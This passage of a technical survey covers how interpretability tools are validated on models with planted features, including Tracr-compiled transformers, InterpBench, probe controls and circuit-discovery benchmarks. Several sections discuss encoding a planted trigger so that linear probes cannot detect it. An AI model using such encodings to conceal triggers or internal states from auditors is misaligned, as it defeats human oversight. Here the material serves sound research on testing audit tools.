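Allowing only linear maps doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an English language model with a direction n that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The paper adds one neuron g, which is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original.

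A swap can still go wrong. Suppose n is −0.5 for singular subjects and the model uses a plural verb when n is above zero. A rotation can define a coordinate halfway between the gender axis g and the number axis n, (g + n)/√2. Replacing its value in a "man" sentence with the value from a "woman" sentence adds 1 to both g and n. This raises n to +0.5, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap makes gender look like the cause of the plural verb, although the model never uses g. Rewriting the prompt with "woman" would expose the mistake here, because the verb would stay singular. The paper reports that trained linear maps found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

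Linear probes can also succeed without any learned structure. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) drew pairs of numbers z between −1 and 1, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine waves, and fed the results to a two-layer network. With about 100 hidden units and random weights, a linear probe already recovered z with an R² (the share of variance that a linear fit explains) close to 1. This is because some weighted sum of enough random curved functions comes close to almost any smooth target.

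A linear probe on a wide random layer is in effect a nonlinear probe whose first layer sits inside the network. So if a wide nonlinear layer follows a planted band code, a linear probe on that layer may read the trigger even if training never changed the layer. A builder who says that a feature is nonlinearly encoded therefore has to say at which layer.

To separate the trained networks from the random ones, Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the fit in reverse, predicting the network's output features f from z:

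R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

Here W and μ are the best-fitting weights and offset. The result is the share of the features' variance that is a linear function of z. This share was about 0.2 for wide networks with random weights, 0.78 for networks trained to report z, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. The forward fit was close to 1 in all three cases.

Reverse predictivity can show that a successful linear probe reads only a small part of a much richer representation. It can't confirm a nonlinear encoding because, as the paper notes, a feature stored faithfully along a curve also scores low. The band code is the extreme case. Its class means are equal, so the reverse fit from the trigger's label is exactly zero.

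### Decodable but not used

Even a feature that training has made easier to decode may play no part in the answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to convert numbers between bases. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the model has to output

y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The models were right on 99.83% of held-out cases. Linear probes at the token for D recovered two intermediate values suggested by the formula, Bᴰ (R² = 1.00) and N/Bᴰ (R² = 0.96). These results could easily have led someone to conclude that the model computes the quotient there and uses it to produce the answer.

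To test this, the researchers replaced what the answer positions read from the D token with what they would have read in a different prompt, and left everything else unchanged. Using a prompt with a different N or B never changed the answer, as it should have if the answer depended on a quotient stored there. When the other prompt had a different D, the model gave that prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. So the D token supplied the digit position, not the quotient. Probes could also read some of the intermediate quantities nearly as well before training as after.

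Darade and Thorat make a narrow claim. They tested one route through the network and did not work out how the answer positions combine N, B and D, so the model may still compute something like the quotient at those positions.

### Controls for a planted test

These results suggest six controls for anyone who builds a model with a planted encoding and runs a tool on it.

| Control | What it rules out |
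|---|---|
| A clean twin with the same architecture and training data but no planted feature | The tool builds the feature from information that such a network stores anyway |
| The same architecture with random weights | The inputs, the architecture or the width of the layer are enough for a hit |
| Limits on the tool's complexity, fixed in advance | Someone tried more and more powerful tools until one gave a hit |
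| Test inputs with new names, topics or styles | The tool memorised its training inputs |
| An interchange intervention on the planted component | The feature is present, but the network doesn't use it |
| A comparison of what the tool found with what the builder planted | The tool joined two unrelated directions |

Comparing against the clean twin matters most for conjunctive codes. If the twin stores x₁ and x₂ linearly, a quadratic probe will recover their exclusive-or from the twin too, so the probe's perfect score on the planted model is not evidence that the exclusive-or was planted.

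The probe on the random network needs as much tuning as the probe on the trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, a pretrained image model, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The average R² was 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. When they chose the probe's penalty on large weights by cross-validation, the random network's score rose to 0.66. A reader who saw only the first baseline would have greatly overestimated the effect of training.

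The builder of a planted code knows the readout, so they have good grounds for setting the complexity limit. They can commit in advance to a linear probe, a quadratic probe and a neural network of a stated size, and report all three scores on the planted, clean and random models. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know the readout. Sutter and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers argued over the same trade-off for probes without resolving it.

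The causal check also needs to replace the planted component with one from an input where the feature has the same value. This should leave the behaviour unchanged, whereas a component from an input where the feature has a different value should change it. The builder can also write φ down instead of training it, for instance as polar coordinates for a ring, so that φ can't learn the algorithm's answers.

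A swap at a single layer can understate how much the network uses a feature. When Darade and Thorat replaced what the answer positions read from the D token at only one layer, the model gave the other prompt's answer 68% of the time, compared with 99.84% when they replaced it at every layer.

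## Transformers compiled from written programs

The controls for a planted test only work if the builder knows where the network stores a feature and which later layers use it. A builder who compiles the network from a written program knows this in advance, because the program determines every weight, whereas one who trains the network has to find it out by experiment. The idea is older than transformers. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) mentions KBANN, a 1994 system that turned logical rules into the layout and starting weights of a network. The best-known compiler for transformers is Tracr, by Lindner and colleagues.

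### From program to weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 as a model of what transformers can compute. A variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each token. If the input is "hello", split into letters, the built-in variable `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

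Two kinds of instruction create new variables. An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, for example multiplying each index by three. It corresponds to an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's activation separately. A select-aggregate operation corresponds to an attention head, the part that moves information between positions. "Select" compares two variables for every pair of positions and marks the pairs for which the comparison is true. "Aggregate" then averages a third variable over the marked positions.

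The program `frac_prevs`, which computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", needs three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr turns a program like this into weights in six steps:

1. It draws the computation as a graph. Here `tokens` feeds `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` feed `frac_prevs`.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. The list is always finite, because the vocabulary and the input length are. With inputs of up to three letters, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
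3. It translates each variable separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks and select-aggregate operations become attention blocks.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the ones it depends on. Tracr does this by rules of thumb, and the result sometimes has more layers than necessary.
5. It builds the residual stream by giving every variable its own dimensions, at right angles to all the others. No other variable uses those dimensions at any layer.
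6. It writes out the weight matrices for a standard transformer without layer normalisation (a step that rescales activations).

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has 14 numbers in its residual stream for each token. Twelve of them describe the input: which token it is, where it stands, and a constant 1 that the layers use as an offset. The other two are `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. For the input "x a c x", preceded by the marker "bos" for the beginning of the sequence, they end up with these values:

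| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens averaged | x | x, a | x, a, c | x, a, c, x |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An MLP computes the first row of values, and an attention head computes the last. The tokens so far include the current one, which is why the first x gets a 1.

An attention head gives every pair of positions a score and then applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. Tracr gives marked pairs a score of 1 and unmarked pairs 0, and multiplies everything by 100. At the last token, the four marked positions each have weight e¹⁰⁰ before division, so each ends up with almost exactly a quarter of the total weight. Softmax weights always sum to 1, even if "select" has marked nothing, so Tracr can give "bos" a score of 1/2. "bos" then receives nearly all of the weight when no other position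 is marked and almost none otherwise.

### One dimension per value or one per variable

RASP doesn't specify how a network should represent a variable, so Tracr requires each variable to be labeled "categorical" (the default) or "numerical". Tracr gives a categorical variable one dimension for each possible value, and sets the current value's dimension to 1 and the rest to 0, which is called one-hot encoding. A numerical variable gets a single dimension, and the coordinate is the value. In `frac_prevs`, the tokens and positions are categorical, while `is_x` and the fraction are numerical.

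A numerical variable is a plain number along one direction, which a linear probe reads exactly, although Lindner and colleagues describe it as the magnitude of a one-dimensional subspace. A categorical variable is just as easy to read, because a probe with a weight of 1 on the dimension for "c" detects whether the token is c.

The label matters when an auditor asks about one particular value. If a program computes a position between 1 and 5, a linear probe can tell whether the position is 3 when the variable is labeled categorical, but not when it is labeled numerical.

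Even the small `frac_prevs` model contains a feature that no linear probe can detect. The feature is whether exactly half of the tokens so far are x, evaluated at the second token after the last layer. This calculation is original to this report.

| Input | `is_x` | `frac_prevs` | Exactly half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a x | 1 | 1/2 | yes |
| x a | 0 | 1/2 | yes |
| x x | 1 | 1 | no |
| a a | 0 | 0 | no |

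The activations of the two "yes" inputs add up to 1 for both `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and those of the two "no" inputs give the same totals. The totals also match in the twelve input dimensions, because each pair has one x and one a in second place. By the argument that ruled out a linear readout for exclusive-or, no weights on the 14 numbers can separate "yes" from "no". The feature is the exclusive-or of "the first token is x" and "the second token is x". However, it would make a poor planted secret, because the model doesn't use it.

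### How layers read a variable

MLPs have no trouble with either kind of storage. For a categorical input, Tracr's MLP is a lookup table. For a numerical input, its first layer sorts the number into buckets and its second layer assigns an output to each bucket. Two ReLU units are enough to build the edge of a bucket:

step(v) = max(0, s·(v − t)) − max(0, s·(v − t) − 1)

This function is 0 up to t, rises linearly to 1 at t + 1/s, and stays at 1 after that. Adding several such steps, each multiplied by the jump in output it should produce, gives a piecewise-linear function. Tracr's second step works out which inputs can occur, so Tracr can choose buckets that keep the error small at those values. An MLP built this way could compute "exactly half" from the fraction, with one step up just below 1/2 and one step down just above it.

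Attention is more restrictive. Tracr requires both of the variables that a head compares to be categorical, and the arithmetic of attention explains why. The score for a pair of positions is a sum of products, each multiplying one number from the reading position (the query) by one number from the position it might read (the key). With one-hot variables, each pair of values has its own weight, so Tracr can write any table of trues and falses into the matrix. If the query and key were single numbers q and k, accompanied only by the constant 1, the score would have to be

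α·q·k + β·q + γ·k + δ

For any given q, the score is a straight line in k, so the largest or smallest key scores highest unless all keys tie. With keys 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a head could never score 3 above all the others.

The variable that the head averages can be numerical, or categorical but only if the head never attends to more than one token, because averaging the one-hot codes for "a" and "c" would produce a vector that doesn't stand for any letter.

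### Packing two digits into one coordinate

Tracr's two encodings do not include the onion representation, in which several items share a direction at different scales. The hand-made example below illustrates what adding it would involve, and is not part of Tracr or any released model.

Suppose the input is "4 7 =" and the builder wants the activation at "=" to hold both digits in one coordinate. An MLP first computes 40 at the first token (ten times the digit) and 7 at the second. An attention head at "=" then averages the two numbers, which gives 23.5, and its output weights double the result to 47. In general the coordinate is

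n = 10t + u

where t is the tens digit and u the units digit. The activation at "=" otherwise represents only the token "=" and its position, so no other copy of the digits is there for a probe to find.

If all 100 pairs of digits are equally likely, the best linear readouts of n do as follows:

| What the probe predicts | Result |
|---|---|
| Value of the tens digit | R² = 0.99 |
| Whether the tens digit is 5 or more | AUC = 1 |
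| Value of the units digit | R² = 0.01 |
| Whether the units digit is 5 or more | AUC = 0.55 |

The linear readout loses the units digit almost completely. As the coordinate rises from 0 to 99, the answer to "is the units digit 5 or more?" switches 19 times, and a single threshold can match only one of those switches. Steering the units digit can also change the tens digit. Adding 1 to the coordinate turns 47 into 48, but it turns 49 into 50.

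To read the digits back, the compiler needs a staircase that rises by one at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90:

t = Σₖ [max(0, n − 10k + 1) − max(0, n − 10k)], for k = 1 to 9

For n = 47, the first four terms are 1 and the other five are 0, so t = 4 and the units digit is n − 10t = 7. The staircase takes 18 ReLU units, and Tracr's MLPs for numerical variables can already compute such functions. A version of Tracr that supported packing would still need a third label, "packed", to record the scale of each item. The compiler could then insert a staircase wherever a later instruction uses one of the digits.

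Intermediate values left in the residual stream would also be a problem. Once an MLP has written the tens digit t into the stream, the units digit n − 10t is a weighted sum of two coordinates, so a linear probe can read both digits perfectly from that layer on. Tracr reserves a variable's dimensions for the whole depth of the network and never clears them. A tester would therefore have to probe between the layer that packs the digits and the layer that unpacks them, or the compiler would have to erase t after use.

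### Packed numbers in hand-written networks

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public suite of compiled models with variables deliberately encoded nonlinearly. The closest models were built for a different purpose. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model agent write the weights of small transformers in code, without training. On 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication, every run with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent reached 100% accuracy on new examples.

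Several of the resulting models store a whole number in one coordinate. One of them finds the smallest prime factor of a five-digit number. An attention head takes a weighted average of the digits, with weights proportional to 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. These add up to 11,111, so multiplying the average by 11,111 gives the number. For example, the input "03127" becomes the single value 3,127.

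Another model computes greatest common divisors and writes the answer one digit at a time. For 84 and 36, the activation holds the answer, 12, as a single number. The model divides 12 by 100 and rounds down to get the first digit, 0. For the second digit, it divides 12 by 10, subtracts what the first digit accounts for, and rounds down to get 1. For the last digit, it subtracts ten times the 1 already written from 12, which leaves 2. The multiplication model does the same with products of up to ten digits, which works only at double precision.

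The agent probably packed the numbers to make the models small. Its instructions put accuracy first and listed a low parameter count as a rough sign of interpretability. On average across runs on these tasks, the agent reached 99% accuracy within the first tenth of its attempts and then shrank the model from about 3,400 parameters to about 200. Based on the arithmetic in the two-digit example, a linear probe on one of these coordinates should recover the leading digit but almost nothing of the last one.

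To check that the models were interpretable, Mehta and colleagues had a language model describe each one in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session of the language model rebuild it from the description. All of the rebuilt arithmetic and other algorithmic models were again 100% accurate. So a network can be simple enough to explain in a paragraph and still store its main variable in a form that a linear probe mostly fails to detect. Such networks would be useful for testing audit tools, although a tester would first have to make sure that no linear copy of the digits remains at the same position.

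### Squeezing a compiled model

Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, which is wasteful, and trained networks probably reuse dimensions across variables. Lindner and colleagues therefore tried to compress compiled models by training a single matrix W that translates between the original residual stream and a smaller one. Every layer reads and writes through W, and all other weights stay frozen. The training loss penalises wrong outputs and any difference between the layers' outputs and the original model's.

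The `frac_prevs` model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. The researchers knew where each variable had started, so they could see what had happened to it in a version with 8 dimensions. The dimensions for the letters a, b and c were gone, since the task only requires recognising x. The variables that matter for the answer mostly kept separate dimensions. The positions now shared dimensions through superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. `is_x` also overlapped with the input dimension for "x", which carries nearly the same information.

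Overlap of this kind adds noise to a linear probe but doesn't by itself make a feature nonlinear. The change in a second program, `sort_unique`, is more relevant here. The program finds each number's target position by counting how many others are smaller. Tracr had stored that position as a one-hot code. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which the compressed model seems to store as a single number.

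After compression, a linear probe for whether the target position is 3 may fail where it would have succeeded before. The storage form changed even though training altered only one matrix and the loss explicitly discouraged such changes, and the change was not visible in the model's answers. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback, because the compiler's labels no longer serve as exact ground truth. Anyone who trains a compiled model further has to check the storage form again afterwards.

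### More programs and newer compilers

Writing RASP programs is slow, which has limited how many compiled models researchers can test on. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 programs with help from language models. They checked each program in five steps, which included comparing the compiled transformer with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs. GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, wrote only 57 of 101 test programs correctly, compared with 96% when asked for the same algorithms in Python. People wrote the rest. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters. All the models use Tracr's two encodings, so they differ much more in what they compute than in how they store it.

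*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler with its own language, which adds loops. The compiler also replaces Tracr's large lookup tables with short lists of rules. A variable can be categorical, numerical or a set, and a set has a 1 in the dimension for each of its members. When a rule uses a numerical variable, the first two layers of the MLP convert the variable into a one-hot code over a list of buckets, and the rules then work on the buckets.

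One of ALTA's example programs checks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s by taking the exclusive-or of each bit in turn with the running result. Exclusive-or is nonlinear, but the compiled MLP writes each new result into its own one-hot dimensions, where a linear probe can read it.

Tracr and ALTA build networks that can only run their program. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) put compiled algorithms into an existing language model, GPT-2-large. They fine-tuned it so that a linear projection of its residual stream matched the residual stream of a Tracr model running the same task. To make the model rely on the projected subspace, they also replaced everything outside it with activations from another example during training. The fine-tuned models were 95.0% accurate at addition, 99.2% at counting and 99.9% at checking a kind of bracket sequence. Adding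 noise to the subspace reduced accuracy much more than adding it in random directions, which suggests that the models used the subspace.

Training rewarded the model for making the variables readable by a weighted sum, so the ground truth is linear by construction and finding it is an easy test for a linear probe. The planted algorithm also didn't generalize reliably. The bracket checker stayed above 96% on new kinds of sequences, but the adder got only 0.9% of four-digit sums right, and the counter got 2.8% on inputs three times as long. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model may not represent the same variables on inputs far from its training data. If so, a tester no longer knows what the correct finding is for those inputs.

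Newer compilers write directly into the weights of pretrained models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on a compiler that puts a working computer into a Qwen model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) adds arithmetic circuits to IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B without training. The modified models solved 99.17% and 100% of six-digit problems, compared with 42.2% and 61.7% for the same models fine-tuned on 12,800 examples. The circuits run in dimensions added to the residual stream, 1,140 of them in the Granite model, so a tester knows which part of the activation is planted.

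Normalisation in current language models rescales each activation before every layer reads it, by a factor λ that can vary more than 250-fold, so a stored number x reaches the layer as λx. Tracr avoids this problem by leaving out normalisation. Sah solves it by storing a fixed reference r next to x. Normalisation multiplies both by the same λ, so their ratio stays the same.

As a side effect, this gives the number a mildly nonlinear encoding. Before rescaling, a weighted sum of the activation's components gives x exactly. After rescaling, a linear probe can still tell whether x/r is above some value c, because λx − c·λr has the same sign as x − c·r. But no weighted sum of λx and λr gives x when λ varies, since doubling λ doubles the sum. A probe's result on this model could thus depend on whether the tester took the activations before or after normalisation.

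### A minimum bar

Lindner and colleagues warn that results on compiled models don't necessarily carry over to trained ones, and say testers should treat them as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique." Compiled models are simpler than trained ones and fit the assumptions that interpretability researchers already make. Tracr also lines up its variables with individual coordinates of the residual stream, so a person can read them off a printout. If a test needs to hide the variables, Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the coordinates. A person could then no longer read the variables off a printout, but a linear probe could still get the same score, because its weights can be rotated in the same way.

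Tracr models also contain only the components that the program needs (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026), so testing a tool on one gives little evidence about false alarms in a network with thousands of unrelated features.

It is less clear what to conclude when a tool fails. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, which are far sparser, so a failure would be strong evidence against the method. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, since some methods might depend on properties that only trained models have. SAEs may be one such method, because they are designed to separate many features that share a few dimensions, and no two variables share a dimension in an uncompressed Tracr model. Thurnherr and Scheurer's view seems right for linear probes, because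 every variable in a Tracr model is available as a weighted sum, so a linear probe should be able to find it.

There is some evidence that trained networks resemble compiled programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small trained transformers. They often recovered simple programs when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on. But this evidence comes from small models on algorithmic tasks, and two networks can run the same program while storing its variables differently, as the compressed sorting model did.

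Language models can now produce a much wider range of test networks than people writing RASP by hand. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Two models then independently translated the weights back into Python code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Goworek and colleagues suggest using such networks as more varied and realistic test cases for interpretability tools, but note that someone would still have to show they are relevant to trained networks.

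The same study found a limit to what anyone can plant this way. The networks Astra wrote to recognise handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design. Breakout has a strategy that fits into a few rules, but nobody can write rules that recognise a handwritten 9 as well as a trained network does. Many features that matter in an audit, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model is being tested, are probably also hard to capture well in written rules.

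## Transformers trained to follow a known algorithm

Interchange intervention training lets a builder specify the part of an algorithm that is easy to write down and leave the rest to ordinary training. This suits tasks with handwritten digits, since it's easy to write rules for what to do with a digit but hard to write rules that recognise one well. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried the method on such a task in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The network sees four handwritten digits in a square, and the top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer: 0 to 3 mean the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The written algorithm has one variable for each digit and a rule for choosing among them, but doesn't specify how to get from pixels to digits.

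### Training on swapped activations

An auditor uses interchange interventions to test a guess about a finished network. Here the builder uses the same swaps to shape the network during training:

1. The builder matches each variable V in the algorithm to a component C of the network, such as an attention head.
2. For a base input b and a source input s, the builder runs the algorithm on b, but gives V the value it has on s.
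3. The builder runs the network on b, but gives C the activation it has on s.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's.

The loss adds up the differences over many pairs of inputs:

Σ Loss(algorithm(b, V from s), network(b, C from s))

If this sum is zero over all pairs, swapping C always has the same effect as swapping V.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where true is 1 and false is 0. It has two hidden units, one matched to p and the other to q:

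h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q,  h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1, which is correct for all four inputs. But its output can be wrong after a swap. If p is false and q is true in the base input, and the reverse holds in the source input, then taking p from the source makes the algorithm compute "true and true" and output "true". The network adds 0.45 and 0.5 to get 0.95, and outputs "false". Over all 32 possible swaps, the network's output matches the algorithm's 81.25% of the time. One training step raises this to 100% without changing any of the outputs when nothing is swapped.

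The digit puzzle's test images had digits in corners where those digits had never appeared during training. A network trained only on correct answers got 0% of these images right, and one trained with swaps got 93.9%.

### What 3x + 2 leaves open

The swaps involve only components that the builder has matched to a variable. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses an algorithm that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which is supposed to do the computation, to show why this is a problem. The numbers below are one way to fill in the example.

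Suppose component A is the matched one but only copies x. Component B multiplies A's output by 3, and component C adds 2. With x = 1 in the base and x = 5 in the source, swapping A gives 3·5 + 2 = 17, as the algorithm requires. The same holds for every other pair, so the training loss is zero. But swapping B alone also changes the answer from 5 to 17, so B is part of the mechanism. The builder's records list B as doing nothing, so if an audit tool correctly reported B, the builder would count the report as a false alarm.

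Gupta and colleagues close this gap by also swapping unmatched components and penalising any change in the answer. They call the extra term the strictness loss:

Σ Loss(correct answer for b, network(b, U from s))

where U is an unmatched component. When U is B, the network answers 17 where the correct answer is 5, so training has to move the multiplication out of B. A third term rewards correct answers when nobody swaps anything.

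An unmatched component can still contribute a constant. If A computes 3x, B always outputs 2, and the model adds them, swapping B's output between inputs has no effect, but setting it to zero changes the answer from 5 to 3 when x = 1.

### The InterpBench models

InterpBench is a public collection of 86 small transformers trained with all three terms. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a program compiled with Tracr. The last follows a simplified version of the algorithm that other researchers proposed for indirect object identification in GPT-2. The published evaluation covers the indirect-object model and 16 of the program-based models, and Gupta and colleagues added the other 69 later. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, flagging spam by keyword, and computing the fraction of tokens so far that are "x".

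The trained transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, whereas the compiled ones usually have one or two. This leaves some heads with no job, so a tool has something to reject. The researchers matched each head in the compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and trained each of the 16 main models until it passed two tests on held-out inputs:

- **Interchange intervention accuracy of 100%**: swapping a matched component always gives the algorithm's answer.
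- **Strict accuracy of 100%**: swapping an unmatched component never changes the answer.

The later models come very close to these marks. In training them, the researchers swapped a random half of the unmatched components at once. If training swaps only one at a time, a network can learn backup behaviour, in which the other unmatched components make up for the swapped one.

The ground truth is less reliable under other interventions. One of the 16 main models subtracts the fraction of closing tokens so far from the fraction of opening ones, and in that model, setting a single unmatched component to zero could change every answer. A constant contribution like B's would produce this result. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Replacing all the unmatched components with their average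 activations is gentler, yet it still caused large errors in the model that computes the fraction of x's, a number between 0 and 1. No answers were within 0.05 of the correct value, and 84% were within 0.25. A tester can therefore trust the labels for swaps between real inputs, but not for every way of disabling a component.

### How natural the trained models look

Gupta and colleagues compared these models with compiled transformers and with "natural" ones, which they trained only on correct answers. They used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare the models' weight distributions on the fraction task. They also ran a circuit-discovery method at several levels of strictness, disabled everything it excluded, and recorded the remaining accuracy. They then correlated those accuracies with the natural model's.

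| Model | Difference in weights from natural | Correlation with natural |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with swaps only | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Trained with swaps and strictness | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Training clearly removes much of what makes compiled models look artificial. Stricter training may make the models slightly less realistic, although Gupta and colleagues consider the differences between the two trained versions too small to support a claim. Neither measure reveals much about how a model stores a variable, since two networks with nearly identical weight histograms can encode the same variable quite differently. The models also have unusually small gradients, which may put gradient-based tools at a disadvantage. The gradients may be small because the researchers trained the models to 100%.

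### Rankings of circuit-discovery methods

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a task, and circuit-discovery methods search for it automatically. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of all connections at once, and its variant EAP-IG averages gradients over several intermediate points. Subnetwork probing learns which parts it can switch off.

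In 2024, Gupta and colleagues scored each method by how well it separated the connections in the planted circuit from the others. ACDC scored highest, but its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). A version of subnetwork probing that works on connections was a close third. The version that works on components did clearly worse, and plain EAP came last. An earlier comparison, using circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

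Later results favour EAP-IG, though each study used a different measure. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained their own indirect-object model in the InterpBench style. One version of EAP-IG had the highest AUC for picking out planted connections, 0.81. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, instead of estimating it, scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of random guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing them together.

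Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, counted wrongly included and missed connections on the 16 main models and the indirect-object one. EAP-IG made 2.98 errors on average and EAP made 3.61. Their method, which fits sparse linear regressions to activations without any swaps, made 3.16 in a third of EAP-IG's running time. A nonlinear version made 2.84 but took longer. For all the linear-regression and attribution methods, most errors were missed connections, so auditors using them have more reason to check for omissions than for wrongly included connections.

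Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four methods on ten of the later InterpBench models. They cut every circuit to the size of the planted one, replaced everything outside it with activations from another input, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. EAP-IG's circuits averaged at least 99.7% on every model. ACDC's averaged between 96.6% and 99.4%, while EAP's fell to 26% on one model. The planted circuits scored between 97.3% and 100%, and EAP-IG's matched or beat them on all ten models. A circuit can evidently score higher than the planted one, so a high score doesn't prove that a method has found the planted circuit.

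Researchers who study ordinary models have no list of true connections, so they must rely on similar scores. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing how one disables the rest of the network can reverse the ranking of methods. Geng and colleagues found an extreme case in a model that swaps neighbouring list elements. They replaced parts of the planted circuit with unrelated connections, then scored each circuit with everything outside it set to zero. The damaged circuit scored higher than the planted one in 72% of comparisons, although in those comparisons it reproduced the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

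### Location without form

InterpBench specifies which head or MLP carries a variable, but not how that component encodes it. Suppose the builder matches an attention head to a variable that records whether a trigger is present. In one network, the head writes +1 on some axis when the trigger is present and −1 when it is absent. In another, the head uses the band code, writing a value near zero when the trigger is present and either +1 or −1 when it is absent. As long as the later layers decode these values correctly, both networks pass every swap and have the same losses. A linear probe on the head's output detects the trigger perfectly in the first network but has an AUC of 0.5 in the second.

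This happens because all three losses depend only on the model's answers, and each swap copies the component's entire output. If training changes the encoding inside a component and the later layers adapt to it, the answers stay the same.

The "p and q" network contains a small example. After the training step, the unit matched to p computes roughly

h₁ = 0.50p + 0.05q

so it takes the values 0, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.55. Its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, yet it stores q as well as p, at a tenth of the scale. This is a two-item onion, and the best linear probe for q on this unit alone has an AUC of 0.75. It does no harm here, because the other unit stores q at full scale and a probe on both units can read it. But a perfect score did not rule it out.

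Most InterpBench models may well learn linear codes for the algorithm's variables, since every head and MLP starts by taking weighted sums of its input. A tester can check this because the algorithm gives each variable's value on every input. Gupta and colleagues proposed studying how their models represent these variables but left this for future work. They also didn't test SAEs, reasoning that a small model with a single task has too few features.

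*MIB* has separate tracks for finding the right component and for finding the variable inside it. Mueller and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2 2B easy science questions and looked for the variable that holds its answer. Averaged over layers, directions trained with distributed alignment search reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 88%, a selection of the activation's ordinary coordinates reached 82%, and SAE features reached 70%. Nobody planted that variable, so these figures can't show whether SAE features scored lower because of how the model stores it.

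### What would fix the form

Swapping smaller parts of an activation narrows down where a variable is stored. In a navigation task, Geiger and colleagues divided a vector of 75 numbers into three blocks of 25 and matched them to the size, colour and shape of a target object. Gupta and colleagues suggest matching variables to subspaces instead of whole heads. Neither approach determines how a variable is encoded within its block or subspace, and even a single coordinate can hold a band or onion encoding.

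Swaps between different variables constrain the code a little more. In the digit puzzle, Geiger and colleagues also moved activations between corners, for example using the bottom-right digit's activation in the top-left position. This works only if the network stores digits the same way in every corner, so the swaps make the corners share a code without determining which one. Without these swaps, accuracy on the new images dropped from 93.9% to 0.1%.

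To get a linear encoding, the builder can add a linear classifier that predicts the variable from the matched component, and let the classifier's errors adjust the network's weights too. The classifier alone did not help with the digit puzzle. Accuracy on new images stayed at 0%, and interchange intervention accuracy was 20.5%, about the same as with ordinary training. Combining the classifier with swaps gave the best results, with 96.0% accuracy on new images and 96.6% interchange intervention accuracy. The swaps make the network use the component, while the classifier ensures that a weighted sum of the component's values can recover the variable.

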